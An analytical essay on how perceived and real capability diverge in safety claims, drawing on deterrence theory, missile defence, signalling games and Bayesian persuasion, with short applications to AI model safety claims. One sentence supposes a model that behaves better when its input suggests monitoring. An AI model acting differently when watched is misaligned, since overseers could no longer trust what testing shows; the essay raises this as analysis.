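# When perceived capability matters more than real capability in safety claims

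## Why beliefs about a system can matter as much as the system

Some systems work partly through what other people believe about them. Weapons meant to prevent a war are the clearest case. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that answers any American nuclear attack by killing every living thing on the planet, without waiting for a human order. The Soviet ambassador reveals the machine only after a rogue American general has launched an attack, and Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, complains that its whole point "is lost … if you keep it a secret". *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the machine as militarily effective, because it guaranteed retaliation, but politically ineffective, because the other side had never heard of it. An earlier announcement might not have been enough either, since one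 American general in the film takes the ambassador's news for a communist trick.

A system's real capability is how well it would perform in the conditions its makers intend it for, and its perceived capability is how well a given audience believes it would perform. The two can differ. The Doomsday Machine had real capability but no perceived capability among the people it was meant to frighten. Outsiders can also believe that a modest system is very powerful, and its makers may have reasons to encourage that belief. An overstatement is a claim that leads its audience to believe in more capability or safety than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone lied. Even an honest test can produce one if it was run under easy conditions and outsiders read too much into the result. A true claim is not an overstatement just because a company published it for profit.

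### Deterrence and missile defence

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate so severely that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. In deterrence by denial, the state persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) treats both as ways of changing how an adversary weighs losses, benefits and risks. According to Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), denial requires a state to demonstrate both the ability and the will to fight.

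Either way, the effect depends on what somebody believes. Glenn Snyder, the Cold War theorist who did much to establish the distinction, wrote that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* sets out what the attacker has to estimate in each case. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker may doubt that the defender would carry it out, particularly if it would bring a nuclear strike in return. Resistance on the battlefield does less damage, but the attacker can count on meeting it. Snyder thought that no absolutely sharp line separates the two.

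Intercontinental ballistic missiles, rockets that can send an explosive warhead through space and across an ocean, made denial look hopeless for much of the Cold War. As a result, the threat to inflict harm came to dominate strategic thinking, according to Austin Long's 2008 survey of deterrence research for RAND, a policy research organisation with roots in the US Air Force.

Missile defence is an attempt to bring denial back. The American system against long-range missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, relies on interceptors, missiles that destroy an incoming missile or warhead. Sankaran and Fetter describe the sequence in a 2022 article on defending the United States against North Korea. Sensors in space detect the launch within seconds, and radars on the ground keep tracking after the rocket motor burns out. The radars guide an interceptor towards a predicted meeting point, where a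 "kill vehicle" has to identify the warhead and collide with it. An attacker can make that last step harder with decoys, objects that travel with the warhead to draw the defence to the wrong target. Such countermeasures cost very little compared with the missile, so people who agree on every detail of the hardware can still disagree widely about how well it would work.

### Attacks that never come and attacks that fail

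A missile defence is valuable because it deters some attacks and stops others. Deterrence depends on perceived capability, since attackers hold back when they expect to fail, while stopping an attack depends on real capability. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how the two interact.

Let *q* be the real chance of interception and *b* the chance that the attacker believes in. The attacker gains *G* if the attack succeeds and pays a cost *K* for attacking at all, including whatever retaliation it expects. It attacks if

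(1 − *b*)*G* > *K*.

This condition does not depend on the real chance *q*. With *G* = 10 and *K* = 4, the attacker goes ahead if it thinks its chance of getting through is above 40%, so it is deterred if it thinks the chance of failure is at least 60%. Yamashita gives a similar formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to hold when *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*. Here *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* and *R* are the cost and damage the aggressor expects, and *B* is its benefit. If *p* is instead the chance that the attack fails, and the attacker loses *K* only when it fails, the threshold in the example rises from 0.6 to about 0.71, but the rest of the reasoning still holds.

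Suppose that the defence really stops 30% of attacks (*q* = 0.3), that each successful attack does damage of 100, and that 5% of would-be attackers ignore deterrence. If the others believe *q* is 0.8, only the 5% attack. 70% of their attacks succeed, so the expected loss per would-be attacker is 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5. If everyone knows *q* is 0.3, everyone attacks, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 100 = 70.

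| Real chance of interception | Expected loss if attackers believe 0.8 | Expected loss if attackers know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the real interception rate from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 1 unit while attackers believe the bluff, compared with 20 if they know the truth. Better interception helps only against attacks that take place, and the bluff has already prevented nineteen out of every twenty. A successful bluff therefore weakens the incentive to improve the system, most sharply near the threshold. For a defender whose performance is public knowledge, going from 0.5 to 0.6 is the best investment available, because it deters nearly all attackers and cuts the loss from 50 to 2. For a defender who is bluffing, the same improvement reduces the loss by half a unit.

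This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the bluff lasts. If attackers discover the truth with probability *r*, raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.5 saves 1 + 19*r*, or 2.9 when *r* is 0.1. A defender who takes the risk of exposure seriously therefore has more reason to keep improving, though still far less than an honest one. The second assumption is that only 5% of attackers ignore deterrence. If half did, the same improvement would save 10 even under a perfect bluff.

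Losses can also rise when attackers underestimate a defence. Suppose a defence stops 70% of attacks, but attackers believe it stops only 30%. They all attack, and the expected loss is 30, compared with 1.5 if they had known how good it was. The Doomsday Machine failed in the same way, but more severely. The owner of a strong system therefore has an honest reason to advertise its strength, unless the publicity would help an enemy find a way round it.

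A more basic objection concerns *K*. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argued that a small hostile state with a few vulnerable long-range missiles already faces near-certain devastation if it fires them at the United States, so a missile defence would add almost nothing to deterrence. In the model's terms, *K* is already larger than *G*, so *b* stops mattering. The defence would still have value against attackers whom nothing deters, such as a regime that is about to fall anyway or a commander who panics, but that value depends only on *q*. Glaser and Fetter allowed an exception for a state whose missiles could survive an American strike. Even if the interceptors did not work, such a state might hesitate if it thought that the Americans *believed* themselves invulnerable, since they would then be readier to retaliate.

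I would not rely on the model to settle that dispute, but it shows that the dispute depends on how much retaliation already deters. The less it deters, the more a belief in the defence matters.

### How much of the value rests on belief

A nuclear deterrent is at one end of the scale because nearly all of its value depends on belief. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, in a passage quoted in RAND's survey, that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars but from then on would be to avert them. An arsenal that its owner has to use has already failed at that purpose. Real capability matters chiefly because the belief is hard to maintain without it. A missile defence is in the middle, for the reasons given in the example.

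Beliefs matter least for safeguards against accidents, because accidents are unintended and so can't be deterred. Glaser and Fetter suggested that the United States and Russia install devices that would let their leaders destroy a missile launched by mistake. The value of such a device would depend on its real chance of working, regardless of what either government believed about it.

False confidence can still do harm around a safeguard of this kind, because people who trust it may take less care. Beliefs can also make the accident more likely. Some American politicians promoted a limited missile defence as protection against an accidental Russian launch. Glaser and Fetter answered that many such launches would overwhelm it, since a single submarine carries between 48 and 200 warheads. They added that Russia might worry about its deterrent and respond by keeping more missiles ready to fire.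 A false alarm in 1995 showed that the danger was real. A Norwegian scientific rocket set off a Russian warning serious enough to activate President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase".

A company's claim that its AI model is safe usually mixes these cases. Part of the claim concerns misuse. If a developer says that its filters catch people who ask for help with a weapon, some of those people may not try. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) summarises the psychology behind this: people adjust their conduct towards rules according to how likely they think they are to be caught and punished. But the attack threshold suggests a limit. Someone who can rephrase a blocked request and try again loses almost nothing by being blocked, so *K* is very small. With *G* = 10 and *K* = 0.1, that person would be put off only if they put the chance of being stopped at 0.99 or more. The filter has to work against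 anyone less convinced.

Another part of the claim concerns what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. It may delete files it should have kept, or give a patient the wrong dose. Like a claim about an accident safeguard, this part may reassure a regulator, but publishing it does not make such faults less likely. A model that behaves better when its input suggests monitoring would be a partial exception, though the improvement might disappear when the signs of monitoring do.

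### Who hears the claim

A public claim reaches everyone at once, and its audiences have different decisions to make.

| Audience | If it believes that a missile defence works, it may | If it believes that an AI model is powerful or safe, it may |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker or misuser | give up, or deliver the weapon by another route | give up, or turn to a model with weaker safeguards |
| Rival state or company | build more missiles and better decoys | speed up its own programme to match a powerful model |
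| Regulator or testing authority | approve the system for service | allow release with fewer checks |
| Legislature | pay for more interceptors | fund the technology, or leave its makers to regulate themselves |
| Investors | buy shares in the contractors | finance the next model |
| Public | feel protected and support a bolder foreign policy | rely on the model for more serious matters |
| The owner's own leaders | take greater risks in a crisis | deploy the model with less supervision |

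The last row is easy to overlook because the owner is expected to know what the system can do. In 2017, President Trump told a television audience that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time", according to Scientific American's *We Can't Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*. *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences* (Negin, 2017) put the system's success rate in tests since 1999 at 56%. An article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on national security, warned that such confidence might tempt a president to strike North Korea first, expecting the interceptors to stop any missiles that survived.

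Even an accurate belief can raise the danger. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, modelled a crisis in which each side decides how much risk of nuclear war it will run before backing down. The highest risk worth running is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from prevailing, *s* the loss from submitting and *d* the loss from a nuclear attack. A defence of effectiveness *e* reduces *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*. If *w* and *s* are both 10 and *d* is 100, the limit is about 18% with no defence and 33% with one that stops half of all attacks. The defended state will run more risk, and its opponent can no longer be sure which of them will yield first. Powell found that the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States rises as the defence improves, and falls again only once the defence is very good.

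Rivals also hear claims meant for other audiences. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to use worst-case analysis and, when in doubt, assume that American defences would work, so even an ineffective system could reduce Russian confidence in its own deterrent. Sankaran and Fetter describe a similar prediction from the 1960s, when Pentagon analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would answer a nationwide American defence with more or better offensive missiles. The armed forces disagreed, arguing that Moscow could not afford to match every American deployment. In January 1967, President Johnson's scientific advisers overwhelmingly told him that the defence would not work against a Soviet attack.

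## When an inflated claim is believed

A claim changes what people do only if they believe it, and most audiences know that a weapon's owner has reasons to boast. Economists and political scientists usually study such claims by assuming a rational audience that considers the speaker's motives and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. Such an audience can be wrong about a particular system, but if it understands the speaker's methods and motives, the speaker cannot mislead it on average.

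### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make just as easily whether it is true or false. Suppose the owner of a missile defence could prevent an attack just by announcing that the defence works. The owner of a poor system would make the same announcement, so the attacker would learn nothing from it.

Talk can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

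For example, suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to rely on it exactly as much as it deserves, and the maker wants the buyer to rely on it by 0.1 more than that. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, because the maker would inflate it. But the maker can credibly report whether the quality is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", which leads the buyer to a reliance of 0.15 or 0.65. If the true quality is 0.25, the maker would like a reliance of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the maker has no reason to lie. If the maker wanted the buyer to overrate the product by 0.25 or more, no report could be both informative and credible. The same is true for a defender who wants attackers to expect the best possible interception rate, whatever the truth.

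Diplomats sometimes convey information without sacrificing anything to make it credible. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a case in which Germany privately made its position known to Russia. Scholars commonly treat staking a reputation at home and making an explicit sacrifice as the ways to make a message credible, but German leaders did neither. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* claims only that costless threats *sometimes* cannot change the other side's beliefs in highly adversarial settings. So the argument against believing a boast is strongest between enemies, and weaker between parties who also have something to gain from being understood.

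### How a motive to boast can lead to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both at least $30 is at least as good as war. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. In this example, a settlement becomes impossible once both put their chances above 70%.

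Rational leaders can disagree about their chances in a war because each side has private information about its own forces and plans. Sharing that information could remove the disagreement, but Fearon's main point is that leaders have incentives not to share it honestly. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better settlement, or hide it to protect a surprise attack. In Fearon's bargaining model, letting a state announce its willingness to fight, with no penalty for bluffing, generally changes neither its rival's demands nor the risk of war.

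On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and Russia would have sent the same message if it had been bluffing.

Japan had the opposite problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about the quality of its own army and had clear intelligence on Russian weaknesses. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced any of this, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Fearon attributes Russia's refusal to compromise largely to this mistaken confidence.

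In both cases the audience disbelieved, or never heard, something true. Boasting creates suspicion that also harms states that are telling the truth, though it is harder to say how often this suspicion ends in war. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary but argues that they are not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

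### Claims that are expensive to fake

A costly signal is an act that a party with something to hide would find too expensive to imitate. Spence (1973) illustrated the idea with education in *Job Market Signaling*. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't improve anyone's work in this example, but a unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

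Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. A less productive worker would be left with only 0.5, so he doesn't study. The employer's belief that educated workers are better is therefore correct, and any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same result. The education may still be wasteful. If three quarters of the workers are productive, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.75, and even the productive workers would be better off.

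The example shows that an expensive signal is good evidence of a quality only if sending it is a greater burden for those who lack that quality. More interceptors cost about the same whether or not they work, so a large purchase may show wealth or determination but is weak evidence of performance. A realistic test in front of foreign observers is better evidence. Suppose a hit gains the owner 10 and a miss loses 10. The owner of a system that intercepts 80% of the time expects to gain 6 from the test, while the owner of one that intercepts 30% of the time expects to lose 4, so only the first would volunteer.

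Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the same reasoning to threats and promises between states. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which he acknowledged is puzzling because real leaders sometimes do. Tying hands serves leaders better on average, although it creates a greater risk of war.

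States may be able to bluff partly because real signals combine two effects. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whether or not war comes, but also raises the chance of winning if it does. Bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, raises the more basic objection that states avoid tying their hands. The idea that they do owes much to Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised Kubrick on *Dr. Strangelove*. The film's automatic Doomsday Machine is an extreme example of tied hands. Reiter argues that leaders prefer flexible commitments because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war. If he is right, governments are least willing to send the signals that would be hardest to fake, and their rivals have to judge them on weaker evidence.

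### When silence counts as bad news

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that its owner can withhold but not fake. Two 1981 papers explain why withholding it may not help: Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's model, a salesman with several pieces of data about a product can report or conceal each one, and can be vague, but can't state anything false.

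For example, suppose three equally common defences intercept 80%, 50% and 30% of attacks, and each owner has a proof of their system's rate that outsiders can check. If all three owners stayed silent, an attacker would assume the average, about 53%, so the owner of the best system would do better by publishing the proof. The attacker would then assume that a silent owner had one of the other two systems, which average 40%, so the owner of the 50% system would publish as well. Only the owner of the 30% system has nothing to gain from publishing, and the attacker can identify that owner by the silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom describes the audience's attitude as "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything that matters.

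The argument requires the audience to know that the evidence exists. Suppose that 40% of defences are good and intercept 80% of attacks, while the rest are poor and intercept 30%. Before hearing anything, the attacker expects a defence to intercept 50% of attacks. Suppose also that only half of owners, whether their defences are good or poor, have run a conclusive test, that outsiders can't tell which half, and that owners publish good results and hide bad ones. A silent owner may then have a bad result or no result at all. Silent owners make up 80% of all owners, and silent owners with good defences make up 20%, so the chance that a silent owner has a good defence is 0.2/0.8 = 25%. The attacker therefore expects a silent owner's defence to intercept 42.5% of attacks. That is below 50%, but well above the 30% that the attacker would expect if the owner were known to be hiding a failure.

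Silence also reveals less when proof is expensive. An owner who would gain 5 from proving that a system works will not spend 10 on a demonstration, and an audience that knows the cost will not take the silence as a sign of weakness. Strong owners may also have reasons for secrecy. Japan's silence about its plans in 1904 could have reflected weakness, but a well-prepared attacker would also have kept silent. The owner of an excellent missile defence may refuse to publish test data that would help an enemy design better decoys. When strong and weak owners both have good reasons to say nothing, an audience learns little from their silence. Some states deliberately rely on this, a practice known as strategic ambiguity.

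### A test designed to persuade

An owner may not know how good a system is until someone tests it, and the owner often chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this choice can greatly benefit the owner, even when the audience is fully rational and the owner reports every result truthfully.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge initially thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report everything the investigation finds, but decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is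 exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. This happens in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same reasoning applies to the attacker from the earlier model, who holds back if they believe the chance of interception is at least 0.6. The defence is again either good, intercepting 80% of attacks, or poor, intercepting 30%, with a 0.4 chance of being good. Without further evidence, the attacker expects an interception rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 and therefore attacks.

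The defender now announces a test. A good system always passes, and a poor one passes with probability *x*, which the attacker knows. After a pass, the chance that the system is good is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*x*).

The expected interception rate reaches 0.6 when this chance is at least 0.6, which requires *x* to be no more than 4/9.

| Chance that a poor system passes (*x*) | Chance of a pass | Expected interception rate after a pass | Attacker's response to a pass |
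|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.80 | holds back |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.68 | holds back |
| 4/9 | 67% | 0.60 | only just holds back |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.54 | attacks |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | attacks |

An honest test, with *x* = 0, prevents the attack 40% of the time. The most persuasive test, which is more lenient, prevents it two thirds of the time. If each successful attack does damage of 100, the expected loss is 50 without a test, 42 with the honest test and about 23 with the most persuasive one. A test that every system passes is worthless, because the attacker learns nothing from it.

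Passing the lenient test raises the attacker's expected rate from 0.5 to 0.6, and failing it lowers the rate to 0.3. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.5. The attacker believes exactly what the evidence supports, so the result is not an overstatement, even though the defender chose the test for its effect. The defender gains from the test because a failure leaves it no worse off, since the attacker was going to attack anyway.

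This also explains why the owner of a system with a good reputation may prefer no test. If the attacker already thought the system had a 0.7 chance of being good, the expected rate would be 0.65 and the attacker would not attack. A test could only leave that decision unchanged or reverse it.

The most persuasive test leaves no margin for error. Suppose the defender has misjudged the attacker, who in fact holds back only at 0.65. A pass with *x* = 4/9 then prevents no attacks, while the honest test would still have prevented 40% of them. Robertson found a similar weakness in the courtroom example when the judge dislikes losses more than they like equal gains. If the prosecutor underestimates that dislike, they cannot persuade the judge. A careful tester would therefore set a somewhat stricter standard than the calculated one.

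Other audiences may also need a stricter test. With *x* = 4/9, two in every five systems that pass are poor. A pass is still enough to stop this attacker, but a legislature that wanted to be 80% sure that the system was good before paying for it would need *x* to be no higher than 1/6.

### Why the tester has to follow the rules

These results depend on the tester having to follow the announced rules. Once a system has failed, the defender would rather report a pass. If nobody can prevent that, every system is reported as passing, *x* is effectively 1, and the attacker ignores the result. The defender then does worse than with a strict test, which would have prevented some attacks. An outside inspector who can refuse to pass a system may therefore help the defender as well as the audience.

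Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several ways such a bond can arise. The Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. The tester may even keep a result private, as long as the audience knows which test took place and can verify anything the tester reports. The audience will then treat silence as a failure, as in Milgrom's model. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other form of communication serves the sender better than a freely designed test with a binding promise to report the result. In the missile example, then, no speech or signal could deter a rational attacker more than two thirds of the time.

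Many institutions are only partly bound. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firms that read the report can't tell which they are getting. Suppose the missile tester is independent with probability *c*, and otherwise announces a pass regardless of the result. If the official standard passes a poor system with probability *x*, a poor system passes overall with probability *cx* + (1 − *c*), which must be at most 4/9 to deter the attacker. The more the audience suspects interference, the stricter the official standard has to be. If the tester is independent 80% of the time, the standard can let through at most 31% of poor systems. If it is independent less than 5/9 of the time, even a perfect official test can't deter the attacker.

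### Audiences that are easier to mislead

Real audiences do not always reason this carefully. Fearon contrasts the rational account of war with that of the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who attributed rival nations' confidence in victory to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Blainey also blamed patriotic feeling and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with people who agree with them. An audience that hopes a defence will work may overestimate its quality from the start. If a hopeful minister started with 0.6 instead of the attacker's 0.4, the minister would expect an interception rate of 0.6 before any test, and a meaningless pass would not correct the error. Wishful thinking can also lead an audience to reject a true claim. A Russian leader in 1904 who was attached to the idea of Russian superiority could easily have dismissed evidence of Japanese strength.

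Deference to experts can also lead people to believe inflated claims. A legislator who can't interpret radar data has to rely on an expert who can, and will give that expert's opinion too much weight if he or she doesn't know that the expert's income depends on the programme. Honest opinions can support an inflated claim too. Fearon observes that military analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions simply because the problem is so complex, so an owner can ask ten of them and quote the most optimistic.

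Some audiences never see the rules of the test. If they hear only that the system passed, and assume that a poor system would have failed, they will expect an interception rate of 0.8. The evidence supports only 0.6 if *x* = 4/9, and only 0.5 if every system passes. The tester can therefore pass every system and still convince them. If some attackers are trusting in this way and the rest are fully informed, the test with *x* = 4/9 deters both groups two thirds of the time, while a test that every system passes always deters the trusting attackers and never deters the informed ones. Passing every system is better for the defender only while more than two thirds of attackers remain trusting.

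Selective reporting can mislead people even when every published result is true. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. The buyer in that model knows about the selection and allows for it, but a buyer who doesn't know may be badly misled. Suppose the owner of a missile defence runs ten realistic tests and publishes three hits. A poor system would produce at least three hits in ten about 62% of the time, so someone who knows about all ten tests should expect an interception rate of only 0.56. Someone who thinks there were only three tests would expect 0.76. An attacker who expected 0.56 would still attack, but an expected rate of 0.76 is more than enough to prevent the attack.

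## How states hide, reveal and bluff about weapons

Even a state that can prove it has a weapon may not want to, because some weapons stop working once the enemy understands them. Unlike a tank, a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics works only until someone repairs the flaw. Green and Long call such tools clandestine capabilities. A state that keeps one secret gets no deterrence from it. If the state merely announces that it can disable the enemy's missiles, the enemy has little reason to believe it, since a bluffing state could say the same, and a demonstration may show the enemy what to repair.

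States sometimes stay silent even without this excuse. Mahnken (2020) points out in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a real counterpart to Kubrick's Doomsday Machine, and for some time told nobody.

### When a secret is worth giving up

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. The earlier attack model shows why both conditions matter. Suppose everyone thinks a defence stops 30% of attacks, but a secret technique raises the real rate to 80%. As before, a successful attack does damage of 100, and attackers hold back if they expect the defence to stop at least 60% of attacks, except for the 5% who attack regardless.

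| What the defender does, and what follows | Who attacks | Real interception rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the technique secret | everyone | 80% | 20 |
| Reveals it, and attackers find no answer | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| Reveals it, and attackers find an answer | everyone | 30% | 70 |
| Reveals it, attackers find an answer, but a second secret technique takes over | everyone | 80% | 20 |

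If attackers find an answer with probability *p*, revealing the only technique gives an average loss of 1 + 69*p*, which is better than secrecy only if *p* is below about 28%. With a replacement in reserve, the average loss is 1 + 19*p*, which is never worse than secrecy.

Green and Long illustrate the argument with cases from the Cold War. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet navy would make its submarines harder to hear. It did so after a spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

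The case for keeping CANOPY WING secret was even clearer. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American electronic-warfare programme from the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited cheaply, and may have done so in the mid-1980s.

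In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept such traffic was useful but not unique, and changing the Soviet air defence force's procedures would have been expensive and unpopular within the force.

These cases fit the two conditions, but they can't show how often governments follow them. Historians learn about a secret capability mainly when somebody leaks or declassifies it, so the best-kept secrets are missing from the record.

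Replying to the article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) accepted that political gains can outweigh military losses, but objected that a state can reveal some things and hide others. For example, it could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while concealing the missile's technical details. Holmes added that secrecy harms military performance, because people who never practise with a weapon use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of an early machine gun that France developed in great secrecy in the 1860s. The army had little chance to learn how to use it, and it made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, continued the debate with an exchange about the spread of technology.

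### Showing an effect while hiding its cause

Green and Long also recommend the compromise that Holmes describes. Their main example is stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect by radar. French intelligence had obtained a file listing much of what Soviet spies were looking for in the West. The United States allegedly used the file to feed the spies false information about how stealth worked, while letting them learn that it did work. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

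The deception may deserve little credit for that. Mahnken describes a 1985 American intelligence estimate that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years because of the limits of Soviet sensors, the enormous scale of the existing defences and the slow pace of Soviet research. The Soviets might therefore have had no answer after three years even if nobody had misled them.

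The disclosures were also less orderly than they would have been under a plan to reveal what stealth aircraft could do and hide how they did it. *Aviation Week* reported on the first American stealth studies in 1975, within a year of their start. In August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing the technology, partly to deflect criticism of the administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The Air Force declared its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

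### Choosing the moment

Mahnken offers five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability:

- how much the rival thinks the capability would change the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to respond
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort countering it would take
- how quickly and easily the revealing state could take its own next step

The criteria about speed and the next step largely repeat Green and Long's conditions. The criterion about effort adds a different motive. A state may reveal a weapon because it *wants* its rival to respond, if the response is expensive and does little good.

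Mahnken goes further and proposes that the United States could hint at capabilities that do not yet exist, or may never exist. For example, it might suggest a breakthrough in finding hidden forces, or progress in a field that few people understand. It could also show off old research projects that failed. Rivals would be more likely to believe such hints from a state that had surprised them before, because they would already suspect it of hiding more.

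A rival can also suspect a bluff. Mahnken himself advises Americans to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian weapons that look "too good to be true", and Chinese and Russian analysts can apply the same test to American hints. False hints also reach legislators and allies, who may plan around a weapon that doesn't exist. The Pentagon ran into some of these problems in the 1980s with a missile-defence deception, the Homing Overlay Experiment.

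The best time to reveal something is also in dispute. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender. They identified three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense:

- **Substituting for force.** One side is much stronger than its rival realises. It reveals a weapon to correct the mistake, instead of sending ships or bombers.
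- **Reducing risk.** The two sides are about equal, but one is gambling that the other will back down. A new weapon reminds the gambler how badly a war could go.
- **Compensating for a setback.** A state has performed poorly in another war and wants rivals to stop treating that performance as a guide. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off more new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

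In each case the rival has to notice the weapon and interpret it correctly. That is hard in a crisis, especially in the second situation, where a leader with poor enough judgement to take the gamble must suddenly assess the new evidence well. Mahnken is more doubtful about revealing weapons in a crisis and thinks a new weapon is unlikely to override the political pressures behind a conflict. Revealing it in peacetime at least gives the rival's analysts time to examine it and persuade their leaders. The CSIS model describes what rational governments should do under its assumptions, so it gives little reason to reject Mahnken's advice.

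### Leaving a rival in doubt

A state can also refuse to say what it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It learns the result privately and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack.

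Each side also knows things about itself that the other doesn't. The big power may be a dove, which does not want to attack, or a hawk, which attacks even if it knows the small power has weapons. It may also be an opportunist, which would attack the small power only if it were unarmed. The small power is usually "normal" but occasionally "crazy", meaning it might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't detect an intention to share them.

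This uncertainty about intentions can stop the unravelling that usually leads observers to treat silence as bad news. An unarmed state refuses inspections because opportunists would attack it if they knew it had no weapons. A normal state with weapons also refuses, because the big power could take a display of them as a sign of a crazy government and attack to disarm it. Observers therefore cannot tell from a refusal whether a state has weapons. Baliga and Sjöström found that the same game also has an equilibrium in which everyone discloses, so the model shows only that ambiguity can last.

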